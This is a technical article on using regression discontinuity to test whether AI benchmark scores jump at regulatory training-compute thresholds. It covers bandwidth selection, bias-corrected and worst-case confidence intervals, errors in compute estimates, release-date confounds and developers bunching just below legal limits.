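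Ghosh and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated data designed to resemble twelve published applications. In all twelve, its typical error was lower than the usual local linear estimator's, by about 5% to 44%. The method's developers ran these simulations themselves and based them on social-science datasets, so the size of the gain may differ for a few dozen AI models. Still, assuming that the curvature is the same on both sides of the threshold is weaker than assuming that the slope is the same, and it allows the slope to change at the threshold.

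### Where local lines fail

The first problem is that there are too few models. With a bandwidth of half a decade, only two of the ten models remain on each side, too few to show any scatter around a line. Both lines reach 49 at the threshold, so the estimated jump is zero, but its standard error is 3.2. Even with all ten models and the wider kernel, 3 points of noise per score would give a standard error of 4.7. A real jump of 8 points would then be less than two standard errors from zero.

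Noise in a narrow window can also produce a large false jump. In a 2020 post, *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that…*, Gelman examined a published finding that candidates for US governor who narrowly won lived 5 to 10 years longer than those who narrowly lost. He reran the study's local linear model and got an estimate of 7.5 years, with a standard error of 2.4.

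Gelman then fitted simpler regressions with a shared slope, adjusting for age and counting each candidate once. The estimate was 1.0 years for elections decided by less than 20 percentage points, 2.4 for those within 10 points and 7.5 for those within 5. In the narrowest window, the fitted slope was steeply negative, so fitting the winners required a large upward jump at the threshold. This fit implied about 30 years of remaining life for a candidate who lost by 5 points, 25 for a narrow loser, 35 for a narrow winner and 30 for someone who won by 5 points. Gelman thought the pattern was more likely to be noise. His regressions differed from the published one in several ways, so the window does not explain the whole disagreement. In 2026, Gelman and Imbens agreed that local linear and quadratic fits, like high-order polynomials, can produce false findings.

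A gap in the data around the threshold causes a different problem, because the fitted lines have to extend across it. Some researchers create one deliberately by leaving out the observations closest to the threshold, which they suspect are unusual. In *Donut Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Noack and Rothe (2023) calculated that leaving out observations within 10% of the bandwidth raises the bias by 41% to 63% and the variance by 53% to 61%, depending on the kernel.

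They also give an example where the estimate depended heavily on the observations closest to the threshold. In data on 202,071 infants, local lines estimated a 0.95 percentage point difference in one-year mortality at a birth weight of 1,500 grams, a threshold that often triggers extra medical care. Without the infants within 3 grams of the threshold, the estimate fell to 0.16 points. Hospitals that round birth weights may differ from those that don't, which could explain the change.

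In compute data, the gap usually exists because nobody has trained a model in that range. Removing the model nearest the threshold on each side raises the standard error in the ten-model example from 1.6 to 2.5, and the false jump on the noiseless logistic curve from 6.4 points to 12.3.

That false jump comes from strong curvature inside the window. The logistic curve bends upwards below the threshold and downwards above it, so at the threshold the lower line is too low and the upper line is too high. If a curve bends the same way on both sides, both lines miss in the same direction and the errors largely cancel. Benchmark scores often follow S-shaped curves, so a local line is especially likely to give a false jump when models near the threshold score around the middle of the benchmark's range. An index without a floor or ceiling, such as the ECI, is less prone to this problem.

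## Choosing the bandwidth from the data

A local line needs a window narrow enough for the curve inside it to be nearly straight, but wide enough to contain a useful number of models. Suppose scores follow the smooth logistic curve

$$m(x) = \frac{100}{1+e^{-2x}},$$

where $x$ is the distance from the threshold in decades of compute. The curve rises from 0 to 100, reaches its midpoint at the threshold and has no jump. If there are 10 models per decade and each score contains 5 points of noise, straight lines with a uniform kernel give roughly these results:

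| Bandwidth (decades) | False jump | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 19.9 | 3.2 | 20.1 |

The last column combines bias and noise by taking the square root of the sum of the squared false jump and the squared standard error. The two narrower windows, half a decade and one decade, are about equally accurate, but almost all the error at half a decade is noise, while about half the squared error at one decade is bias. The best bandwidth lies between them, at about 0.75 decades, with an error of 5.7 points.

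The widest window gives the smallest standard error but by far the least accurate estimate. An analyst who chose the fit with the smallest standard error would report a jump of about 20 points, more than six standard errors from zero.

More data would reduce the noise but not the false jumps. With 100 models per decade, the standard errors would be about a third as large, and the best bandwidth would shrink to about half a decade.

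### A formula for the best bandwidth

Imbens and Kalyanaraman (2009), in *Optimal Bandwidth Choice for the Regression Discontinuity Estimator*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2012, worked out this trade-off for any smooth curve. In a large sample, the mean squared error of the estimated jump is approximately

$$\text{MSE}(h) \approx C_1 h^4\,(m''_+ - m''_-)^2 + \frac{C_2}{Nh}\left(\frac{\sigma_+^2}{f_+} + \frac{\sigma_-^2}{f_-}\right).$$

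The first term is the squared bias. The curvatures $m''_+$ and $m''_-$ measure how fast the slope changes just above and just below the threshold. The bias on each side is proportional to the curvature there and to $h^2$. Curvature in the same direction on both sides cancels, so only the difference between the two curvatures contributes to the bias. Squaring the bias turns $h^2$ into $h^4$.

The second term is the variance. $N$ is the total number of models, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each score. The density $f$ is the share of all models per decade of compute near the threshold, so $Nfh$ is roughly the number of models inside the window on one side. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ are 1/144 and 4 for the uniform kernel, and 1/400 and 4.8 for the triangular kernel.

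Widening the window raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives the bandwidth with the smallest error:

$$h_{\text{opt}} = \left(\frac{C_2}{4C_1}\right)^{1/5}\left(\frac{\sigma_+^2/f_+ + \sigma_-^2/f_-}{(m''_+ - m''_-)^2}\right)^{1/5} N^{-1/5}.$$

The best window is wider when the scores are noisier and narrower when the difference in curvature is larger. It shrinks slowly as data accumulate. Halving it takes 32 times as many models, and the narrower window then contains 16 times as many models as the old one. A forecaster deciding how far back to start an AI trend faces a similar trade-off between noise and bias.

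The formula fails on the logistic example. The curve has zero curvature at its midpoint, so $m''_+$ and $m''_-$ are equal, and the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite bandwidth. Yet a bandwidth of two decades produces a false jump of 20 points, because the curve bends in opposite directions just to either side of the threshold. The formula uses only the curvature at the threshold, which is a good guide only if the window is narrow.

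### Estimating the ingredients

Nobody knows the curvatures, the noise or the density in advance, so Imbens and Kalyanaraman estimate them from the data in three steps:

1. They set a pilot window of 1.84 times the standard deviation of the running variable times $N^{-1/5}$. The number of observations in it gives the density, and the spread of outcomes around the average on each side gives the noise.
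2. They fit a cubic with an added jump to the half of the observations on each side that lie closest to the threshold. The cubic determines the width of two further pilot windows, one on each side. A quadratic fitted in each window then gives the curvature, which is twice the coefficient on its squared term.
3. They put these estimates into the formula, with an addition to the denominator that they call regularisation.

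The addition is needed because curvature is hard to estimate. Suppose each pilot window in the logistic example is one decade wide and contains 10 models. The standard error of each estimated curvature is then about 42 points per decade squared, which is larger than the true curve's greatest curvature (about 38). The difference between the two sides' estimated curvatures has a standard error of 60. If that difference happens to be near zero, the formula gives a huge bandwidth.

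Imbens and Kalyanaraman therefore add the approximate variance of each estimated curvature to the squared difference. For a pilot window of width $h_2$ containing $N_2$ observations, that variance is

$$r = \frac{720\,\sigma^2}{N_2 h_2^4}.$$

In the logistic example, $r$ is 1,800 on each side. With the uniform kernel, it affects the chosen bandwidth as follows:

| Estimated difference in curvature | Bandwidth without regularisation (decades) | Bandwidth with regularisation (decades) |
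|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.96 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| 66 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 120 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The estimated difference averages about 66 in this example, because quadratics fitted over a whole decade pick up the bends on either side of the midpoint. But in about 4% of samples, noise brings the estimate within 5 of zero. Without regularisation, the window in those samples is about two decades or wider, which produces a false jump of about 20 points or more. Regularisation caps the bandwidth at about 0.72 decades.

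Regularisation matters less in a large sample. In the data on 6,558 US elections, the estimated curvatures had opposite signs, and the chosen bandwidth was 26 percentage points of vote margin with regularisation and 29 without. Imbens and Kalyanaraman ran simulations with 100 and 500 observations. With a curve based on the election data, the unregularised bandwidth gave slightly smaller errors but varied about four times as much from sample to sample. When the curvatures on the two sides were nearly equal, the regularised bandwidth was clearly better.

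### Cross-validation

The analyst can also choose a bandwidth by cross-validation, which doesn't require estimating curvature. For each candidate bandwidth, the analyst predicts every outcome near the threshold from a line fitted only to observations on the same side that are farther from the threshold. Each prediction is made at the edge of the data used for it, as is the estimate at the threshold. The analyst then picks the bandwidth with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors.

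Jens Ludwig and Douglas Miller proposed this version for regression discontinuity. Imbens and Kalyanaraman applied a slightly modified form to the election data, scoring only the nearest half of the observations on each side of the threshold, and got a bandwidth of 22 points.

Cross-validation requires the analyst to decide how many observations count as near the threshold, which replaces one tuning choice with another. It also squares the errors on each side separately, so it penalises a bend that both sides share, even though that bend would largely cancel out of the estimated jump. In Imbens and Kalyanaraman's simulations, cross-validation gave substantially larger errors than their own selector. With 10 models on each side of a compute threshold, it would score only about 10 predictions, which is too few to distinguish reliably between similar bandwidths.

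### Why ordinary intervals are too narrow

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true jump in 95% of repeated studies, a rate called its coverage. The ordinary interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has the right coverage only if the estimate is unbiased. At the error-minimising bandwidth $h_{\text{opt}}$, the squared bias is a quarter of the variance, which follows from the derivative that gave $h_{\text{opt}}$. The bias is therefore half a standard error, and the ordinary interval covers the true jump only about 92% of the time, even if the analyst has estimated everything in the formula perfectly.

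A window that is too wide does more damage. In the logistic example, coverage falls from 81% at a bandwidth of one decade to almost zero at two.

Researchers used to deal with this by undersmoothing, which means choosing a narrower window than the error-minimising one so that bias becomes small relative to noise. *When Can We Trust Regression Discontinuity Design Estimates from Close Elections?* (De Magalhães, Hangartner and colleagues, 2025) points out that this throws away data. An analyst with 10 models per decade has hardly any data to spare.

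### Subtracting the estimated bias

In 2014, Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik proposed estimating the bias instead. The analyst fits the usual lines within a bandwidth $h$, then fits a higher-order polynomial within a second bandwidth $b$ to estimate the curvature and, from it, the bias. The analyst subtracts this bias from the estimated jump and enlarges the standard error, because the bias estimate is noisy. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* describes the resulting interval as recentred and rescaled. The interval remains valid at the error-minimising bandwidth, so the same observations can be used for both the estimate and the interval. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) adopts the approach because bias is a particular concern when software has chosen the bandwidth to minimise squared error.

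If the two bandwidths are equal, the correction is equivalent to fitting a local quadratic within the window chosen for a line. In the logistic example with a bandwidth of one decade, the correction changes the false jump from 4.8 points to −0.7 but raises the standard error from 4.5 to 6.7, so the overall error barely changes, from 6.6 points to 6.7. The 95% interval widens from ±8.8 points to ±13.1, and its coverage rises from 81% to about 95%.

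The bandwidth that minimises the error of the estimate is not necessarily the best one for the interval. In *Optimal Bandwidth Choice for Robust Bias Corrected Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Calonico, Cattaneo and Farrell (2018) derived a bandwidth that minimises coverage error, the gap between an interval's actual and stated coverage. They recommend using this bandwidth for the interval and the error-minimising one for the estimate. They also proved that in large samples the coverage error of the corrected intervals is never larger than that of the ordinary ones, and is smaller if the curve is smooth enough.

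### Intervals for the worst case

Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, take another approach. The analyst sets a limit $M$ on how sharply the curve can bend on either side of the threshold. The interval then allows for the largest bias that any curve within that limit could cause:

$$\hat\tau \pm \text{cv}(t) \times \text{SE}, \qquad t = \frac{\text{largest possible bias}}{\text{SE}}.$$

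The critical value $\text{cv}(t)$ is the 95th percentile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean $t$ and variance 1. It is 1.96 with no bias and about 2.65 if the bias can be as large as the standard error. At the bandwidth that minimises the worst-case squared error of local lines, the largest possible bias is half a standard error and the critical value is 2.18. Adding the largest bias to each side of the ordinary interval would raise this to 2.46 and make the interval wider than necessary, because the bias cannot be upward and downward at the same time.

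For local lines with a uniform kernel and evenly spread models, the largest possible bias is $Mh^2/6$. The logistic example bends by at most 38.5 points per decade squared. With that value of $M$, the best bandwidth is 0.66 decades, and the 95% interval extends 12.0 points either side of the estimate. If the analyst doubles $M$ to be safe, the best bandwidth drops to 0.50 decades and the interval extends 13.8 points either side. With either value, the analyst would usually miss a real jump of 8 points.

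The data cannot determine the curvature limit $M$. For example, if there are no models between 10^25 and 10^25.1 FLOP, a continuous curve that gains an extra 8 points in that range fits as well as one with an 8-point jump. If the continuous curve has no kink at either end of the range, its curvature must reach at least 3,200 points per decade squared, about 83 times the limit in the logistic example.

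Armstrong and Kolesár argue that methods that seem to avoid choosing $M$ still choose it implicitly. Undersmoothing, for example, gives correct coverage only if $M$ is below some limit, which they show how to calculate from the bandwidth. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026) likewise treats the problem as fundamental, because without further assumptions no interval can both keep its promised coverage for every allowed curve and become shorter when the data look smooth.

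Armstrong and Kolesár recommend setting $M$ from knowledge of the subject where possible. A forecaster could base it on how steeply scores on earlier benchmarks rose with compute. On a scale from 0 to 100, a logistic with slope parameter $k$ has a maximum curvature of about $9.6k^2$, so a benchmark that rises twice as steeply needs an $M$ four times as large. Reporting the interval for several values of $M$ would show readers how much the conclusion depends on the choice of $M$.

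The choice can change a published result. Armstrong and Kolesár re-examined a study which found that helping counties apply for Head Start funding had a large, significant effect on child mortality. When they allowed for curvature, the uncertainty was much larger than the study had reported, unless they assumed the relationship was almost straight.

### Estimating the limit on curvature

The partially linear regression discontinuity method of Ghosh and colleagues is designed so that the analyst doesn't have to choose $M$. It assumes that the curvature is the same on both sides of the threshold, and it limits how fast the curvature can change rather than the curvature itself. It estimates that limit by fitting a cubic. The software randomly splits the data into two halves, estimates the limit and the noise from one half, and uses them to find the best weights for the scores in the other. It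 then swaps the halves and combines the results. The interval accounts for the largest bias possible under the estimated limit.

In simulations of twelve published applications, Ghosh and colleagues measured accuracy and compared the intervals from four methods. They also tested all four on 500 observations of pure noise, with no relationship between the running variable and the outcome. The ordinary lines used Imbens and Kalyanaraman's bandwidth, and the worst-case intervals used a rule of thumb for $M$.

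| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals in the twelve simulations | Average width relative to ordinary intervals | False positives in pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary local lines | 82.3% to 94.8% | 1 | 7.7% |
| Bias-corrected | 90.1% to 95.2% | 1.14 to 1.35 | 7.1% |
| Worst-case curvature | 96.8% to 99.0% | 1.21 to 2.11 | 4.0% |
| Partially linear | 94.9% to 98.4% | 0.65 to 1.22 | 2.8% |

The lowest coverage for ordinary lines comes from one application, the summer-school data with reading scores. In ten of the other eleven applications, ordinary lines had coverage of at least 93.7%. Bias correction helped most with the reading scores, raising coverage from 82.3% to 90.1%, but this was still too low.

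A likely cause of the false positives in pure noise is that the window contains fairly few observations and the software chose it from the same noisy data. Curvature cannot explain them, because the true relationship is a flat line. Ordinary and bias-corrected intervals may therefore be too narrow in small samples even when the curve is straight.

The worst-case intervals were wider than the bias-corrected ones in all twelve simulations, whereas Armstrong and Kolesár had calculated that worst-case intervals would be about 30% shorter. Their calculation required both kinds of interval to keep their coverage for every curve within the limit $M$. Ghosh and colleagues instead used bias-corrected intervals as the standard software produces them, and these had lower coverage. Part of the extra width comes from guaranteeing coverage for curves that may never occur in practice.

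The partially linear method did best overall, but it was less accurate than the bias-corrected method in one of the older simulation designs that Ghosh and colleagues also tried, with a typical error of 0.090 compared with 0.085. They also acknowledge that for every dataset on which a method works well, someone could construct another that looks the same statistically but on which the method fails. Their simulations, like any such test, are therefore informative only if real data are not like those constructed datasets.

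The method would also work poorly on a typical set of AI models. With 20 models around a threshold, each half of the data would contain 10, and the cubic that sets the limit has six free parameters. A forecaster would then do better to set the limit from outside knowledge, which the rest of the procedure allows.

### False positives in larger samples

In Gelman and Imbens's test at false thresholds, local fits produced significant jumps only slightly more often than expected. In his 2025 comment, Albada reports that local fits can produce too many false positives even when researchers follow best practice, and that the problem gets worse as the sample grows.

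This is easy to reproduce when the bandwidth is fixed. In the logistic example with a bandwidth of one decade, an ordinary 5% test finds a significant jump in about 19% of samples with 10 models per decade. With 100 models per decade, that rises to 92%, because the standard error shrinks while the false jump stays at 4.8 points. A data-driven bandwidth is supposed to prevent this by narrowing the window as data accumulate. In theory, that holds the false-positive rate at about 8% for ordinary intervals and brings it close to 5% for bias-corrected ones. Albada's finding implies that the rate can be higher in practice, perhaps because the selected windows narrow too slowly for some curves. He recommends that researchers routinely check the false-positive rate in their own data.

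Gelman and Imbens agreed in a January 2026 reply. They suggested choosing the weights directly to minimise the worst-case bias, as Armstrong and Kolesár, and Ghosh and colleagues, do, instead of fitting local lines or polynomials. They also advised adjusting for other variables fixed before the threshold could have any effect. In the study of how long political candidates lived after an election, the published regression left out age. Adding age raised the share of variation explained from 1% to 35%.

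The second piece of advice probably matters more for AI models. If models on the two sides of the threshold differ in ways that have nothing to do with compute, no bandwidth can correct for that. Release date is an obvious variable to include, because training methods improve over time.

### Elections decided by lot

Simulation results depend on the curves that the designers choose. De Magalhães and colleagues found a real case in which the right answer is known independently. In local elections in Colombia and Finland, officials draw lots when candidates on the same party list tie for the last seat. The draw is a random experiment that measures the effect of winning exactly at the threshold, where the margin of victory is zero. The researchers compared the results for 463 tied candidates in Colombia and 1,351 in Finland with regression discontinuity estimates based on about 150,000 candidates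 in each country.

The bandwidth and the type of interval made little difference to the estimated effect of winning on the chance of running again. In the Colombian lotteries, winning raised that chance by 14.1 percentage points. The regression estimates were between 18.8 and 19.9 points, within the lottery estimate's margin of error. In Finland, all the estimates were close to zero.

The chance of being elected next time was harder to estimate, because the curve bends near the threshold. These are the estimated effects of winning, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. All the regressions use straight lines, which the bias-corrected versions adjust for curvature:

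| Method | Colombia | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −3.0 (−9.7 to 3.7) | 0.4 (−4.4 to 5.3) |
| Ordinary, error-minimising bandwidth | 5.2 (3.4 to 6.9) | 7.0 (4.8 to 9.2) |
| Ordinary, coverage-based bandwidth | 4.6 (2.5 to 6.7) | 5.6 (2.8 to 8.4) |
| Bias-corrected, error-minimising bandwidth | 4.0 (1.3 to 6.7) | 2.2 (−1.6 to 6.0) |
| Bias-corrected, coverage-based bandwidth | 3.7 (0.4 to 7.0) | −1.0 (−5.9 to 3.9) |

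In the Finnish data, ordinary straight-line fits gave a significant effect of 7 points, while the lottery estimate was close to zero. Bias correction removed most of the discrepancy, and switching to the coverage-based bandwidth, which was about 30% narrower, removed the rest. Narrowing the bandwidth without correcting the bias reduced the discrepancy much less.

The Colombian results are less reassuring, because every regression found a significant positive effect while the lottery estimate was slightly negative. The lottery sample is small, so some of the gap could be chance. If the estimates are treated as independent, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors for ordinary lines and 1.8 for bias-corrected lines with the narrower window. The latter method is better and came closer to the lottery result, but it did not clearly reproduce it.

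Fitting ordinary local quadratics instead of lines raised the Finnish estimate to 11.1 points, even farther from the lottery result. The bandwidth selector had set a window more than three times as wide for the quadratic as for the line, and the extra width added more bias than the squared term removed. Analysts comparing a line with a quadratic should therefore check the window each one uses, and try both at the same bandwidth.

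Even the narrowest Finnish window contained 20,350 candidates. With that many observations, the researchers could narrow the window and estimate the bias. A forecaster with 20 models near a compute threshold would have to accept very wide intervals or assume a limit on the curvature.

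## What compute data can and cannot show about a threshold

The three scaling studies by Wei et al., Ruan et al. and Zhang et al. drew curves across a wide range of compute, but none applied regression discontinuity at a compute threshold. To use it, an analyst would first need enough models near the threshold with known compute.

### How many models lie near each threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 models, released up to mid-2025, that it believes developers trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It gives a compute figure for 25 of them:

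| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 10^25 to 10^25.5 | 14 |
| 10^25.5 to 10^26 | 9 |
| 10^26 to 10^26.5 | 1 |
| Above 10^26.5 | 1 |
| No figure | 8 |

Fourteen models in the half an order of magnitude above the European threshold would be enough for a rough local fit. At the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a local linear fit is impossible because there are nine models in the half an order of magnitude below and only one above, Claude Opus 4, whose compute figure is labelled speculative.

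The list starts at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison group below the threshold has to come from elsewhere. Epoch AI mentions a few models just under it, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. It also found 22 models that it believes are below the threshold, though it cannot confidently rule out that they exceed it.

The researchers' search method may also distort the comparison. They reviewed recent releases from the largest developers directly, but for other developers they picked out leaderboard models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. This search could easily miss a lesser-known model that used a lot of compute and scored badly, which would make the average score above the threshold too high.

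Many developers never publish enough information to estimate their models' training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. If developers that withhold this information tend to build better or worse models than those that publish it, the sample is unrepresentative.

There seems to be no estimate of even this quality for the closed frontier models of 2026. On 22 September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The posts on its *Our latest work* from 30 October to 18 November include a test of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on real work tasks, but none estimates the compute used for a 2026 model.

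*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum discussion, includes a contributor's informal guess that Claude Mythos was trained with about 10^27 FLOP. The calculation assumes about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their top speed, which gives 1.3 × 10^27. Even if that is right, Mythos is about one decade (a factor of ten) above the American threshold, so it would fall outside a half-decade window around the threshold and add nothing to the estimate.

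### How accurate the compute figures are

When a developer doesn't report training compute, researchers usually estimate it by counting operations or from the hardware used. For most language models, the operation count is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of that speed they achieved. The inputs to both methods may themselves be guesses.

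*Compute-intensive models*, a table of estimates from early 2025, puts ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming 500 billion parameters and 8.35 trillion tokens. The token count assumes that ByteDance used about 10% of a reported 500 terabytes of text. If it used 4%, the model would be right on the European threshold. The table labels the estimate speculative, but the later list of 33 models labels the same figure high-precision.

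Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database, attaches a 90% interval to each confidence label. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way (about 0.5 decades), "likely" within a factor of 10 (1 decade) and "speculative" within a factor of 31 (about 1.5 decades). A half-decade window is therefore no wider on each side than the error range for "confident" estimates. Some models have their own intervals, such as GPT-4, whose interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP includes the European threshold. If the error is normally distributed on the log scale, there is about a 7% chance that GPT-4's training compute was below that threshold.

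A third method infers compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a sigmoid of score against compute to models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its scores. In a test on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put two models above 10^25 FLOP that had used less than that. It gave 2.0 × 10^25 for Llama 3 70B, which used 6.3 × 10^24, and 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24.

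These figures are useless for studying jumps, even if they are accurate. The method assumes a smooth curve and places each model where its scores fit that curve, so a model that had made a real jump would get a higher compute figure. The guide to the database tells researchers to leave such estimates out of any analysis of benchmarks against compute. That would exclude at least three of the 14 models just above the European threshold: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo.

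Scores can also affect a compute estimate less directly. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. But the model outperformed Inflection-2, which used 10^25 FLOP, so the researchers assumed it had used at least as much and put it at 10^25 too. That may well be correct, but if analysts regularly move good models up to the threshold and leave weak ones below it, they will create a jump in scores there.

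### How compute errors turn a jump into a slope

Suppose models below 10^25 FLOP score 45 on average and models above it score 53, with no other trend. The models are evenly spread on the log scale, and the recorded compute contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.6 decades. Those values correspond roughly to the "confident" and "likely" labels. The average score at each level of recorded compute is then:

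| Recorded compute (FLOP) | No error | Error of 0.3 decades | Error of 0.6 decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10^24 | 45 | 45.4 | 46.6 |
| 5.6 × 10^24 | 45 | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| Just below 10^25 | 45 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Just above 10^25 | 53 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 1.8 × 10^25 | 53 | 51.4 | 50.3 |
| 3.2 × 10^25 | 53 | 52.6 | 51.4 |

The 8-point jump has disappeared because models recorded just below the threshold are about as likely to actually be above it as models recorded just above, so the two averages meet at 49. If the error in recorded compute is 0.3 decades, about one in five models is actually below the threshold even at a recorded 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

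A narrow bandwidth makes this underestimate worse, because a larger share of the models in the window are placed on the wrong side of the threshold. When the true jump is 8 points and the error in compute is 0.3 decades, local straight lines with a uniform kernel estimate a jump of 0.7 points at a bandwidth of half a decade, 2.5 points at one decade and 4.7 points at two. More data with the same accuracy will not recover the full 8 points.

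### Newer models score higher at the same compute

Because larger models also tend to be newer, Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They took three families of Llama models, each with four sizes trained by one recipe so that the methods stayed the same, and fitted

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b,$$

where $C_m$ is capability, $F_m$ is training compute and $b$ represents the quality of the methods. The average $k$ was 0.168, so a decade of compute adds about 0.39 capability units.

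With $k$ held fixed, $b$ rose by about 0.3 units a year among frontier models, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. By the central estimate, a model released a year later has an advantage equivalent to about 0.8 orders of magnitude more compute.

A false threshold at 10^25.5 FLOP shows how much this can matter. No law uses that figure. Six models within half a decade of it have both a compute estimate and a score in Ho and colleagues' table of notable models:

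| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Release | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | March 2024 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | February 2025 | 2.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | June 2024 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | February 2025 | 2.09 |

The four models above the false threshold score 0.34 units more on average than the two below it. They are also 1.1 years newer on average, which by itself would predict a gap of 0.33 units. The difference in compute would predict another 0.14. So there is nothing left for a jump to explain. (At least three of the six compute figures come from benchmark scores, so the comparison would be poor evidence of a jump in any case.)

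Release dates create a false capability jump when they differ abruptly across the threshold, which can easily happen by chance with a few models on each side. If they rose smoothly with compute, they would only make the curve steeper. An analyst can check for an abrupt difference by running the same local linear fit with release date as the outcome. A six-month jump in release date would produce a false capability jump of about 0.15 units, with a range of 0.05 to 0.25 given the uncertainty in the yearly rate.

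Release date doesn't explain all the differences in models' scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out in the same month, but Claude scored higher with about half the estimated training compute. Its score comes from a setting that let it generate up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, so the comparison mixes training compute with inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer. The published ECI has the same problem because it takes each model's best score across settings such as thinking effort, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

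According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT generation was roughly 100 times larger than the last, but GPT-5 broke that pattern. It still scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, more than half a unit above GPT-4.5. On a chart of capability against training compute, such a gain looks like a sudden rise, and an analyst might attribute it to a nearby threshold.

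### Several versions of one model

Developers often release several models built on the same training run. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model in its projections because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. But the ECI separates versions of GPT-4o released on different days. An analyst who matches ECI scores to compute figures will get several points at the same compute, and the errors in those points will be similar because the models share a base model.

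Suppose 12 scores come from three versions of each of four base models, and the errors within each group of three have a correlation of 0.8. The 12 scores then contain about as much information as 4.6 independent ones. Ordinary standard errors would be too small by a factor of 1.6, and a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 22%.

The simplest remedy is to keep one version of each base model, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, such as the first public release. Analysts can also adjust the standard errors for versions that share a base model, but this is unreliable with few base models.

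Distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, are harder to deal with. A distilled model can use little compute in its own training and still get much of its ability from a model above the threshold. Including it would raise the average ability below the threshold and could hide a real jump. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for a similar reason, but outsiders don't always know which models are distilled.

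### Staying just below a legal line

A legal threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it to 0.99 × 10^25, avoid the European duties, and probably lose almost no capability. If many did so, models would bunch just below the threshold.

A density test checks for bunching by estimating the number of models per tenfold range of training compute on each side of the threshold and testing whether that number changes abruptly there. Comparing scores across the threshold depends on models just above and just below it being alike. Bunching suggests that developers chose which side their models would fall on, so the models may not be alike.

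For example, take 10 models just below the threshold and 10 just above it. On each side, five come from efficient developers and score 54, and five come from ordinary developers and score 46. Both averages are 50, so there is no jump. Now suppose four of the efficient developers above the threshold trim their training runs slightly to get under it, with no noticeable loss of capability. The average below rises to 51.1 and the average above falls to 47.3. The analyst finds a drop of 3.8 points at the threshold, and neither a better curve nor a different bandwidth can remove it.

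Passing the test is weak reassurance when there are few models. If six models lie close to the threshold and each is equally likely to be on either side, a split of five to one or more uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Errors in the compute data also blur any bunching, just as they blur a jump.

The test can also give a false alarm. Epoch AI's list has nine models in the half-decade below 10^26 FLOP and one above. Under the same equal-chance assumption, a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so it looks as if developers avoided the American threshold. More likely, few developers could afford such a run by mid-2025. The first model above 10^26 in the data had appeared only that February. A proper density test has to account for models becoming scarcer towards the frontier.

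The compute estimates show no sign that developers avoided crossing the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Of the 14 models within half an order of magnitude above it, six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. But these models came out while the EU was still working out how to apply the AI Act, so they are weak evidence of what developers have done since.

### Checks an analyst can run

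One check is to repeat the analysis at placebo thresholds, where nothing should change, as Gelman and Imbens did with earnings. If the estimate at 10^25 FLOP is no larger than those at the placebos, it is probably an artefact of the method. The placebo windows should not include the real threshold, and 10^23 FLOP is a poor choice because, as Epoch AI notes, some regulatory frameworks also use it.

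Compute data allow very few independent placebo thresholds. Only five separate windows, each extending half a decade on either side of its centre, fit between 10^20.5 and 10^25.5 FLOP. One is centred on the European threshold and another on 10^23, which leaves three placebos. Even if there were no jump, the estimate at the European threshold would be the largest of the four about a quarter of the time. Overlapping windows would give more placebos, but they would reuse the same models.

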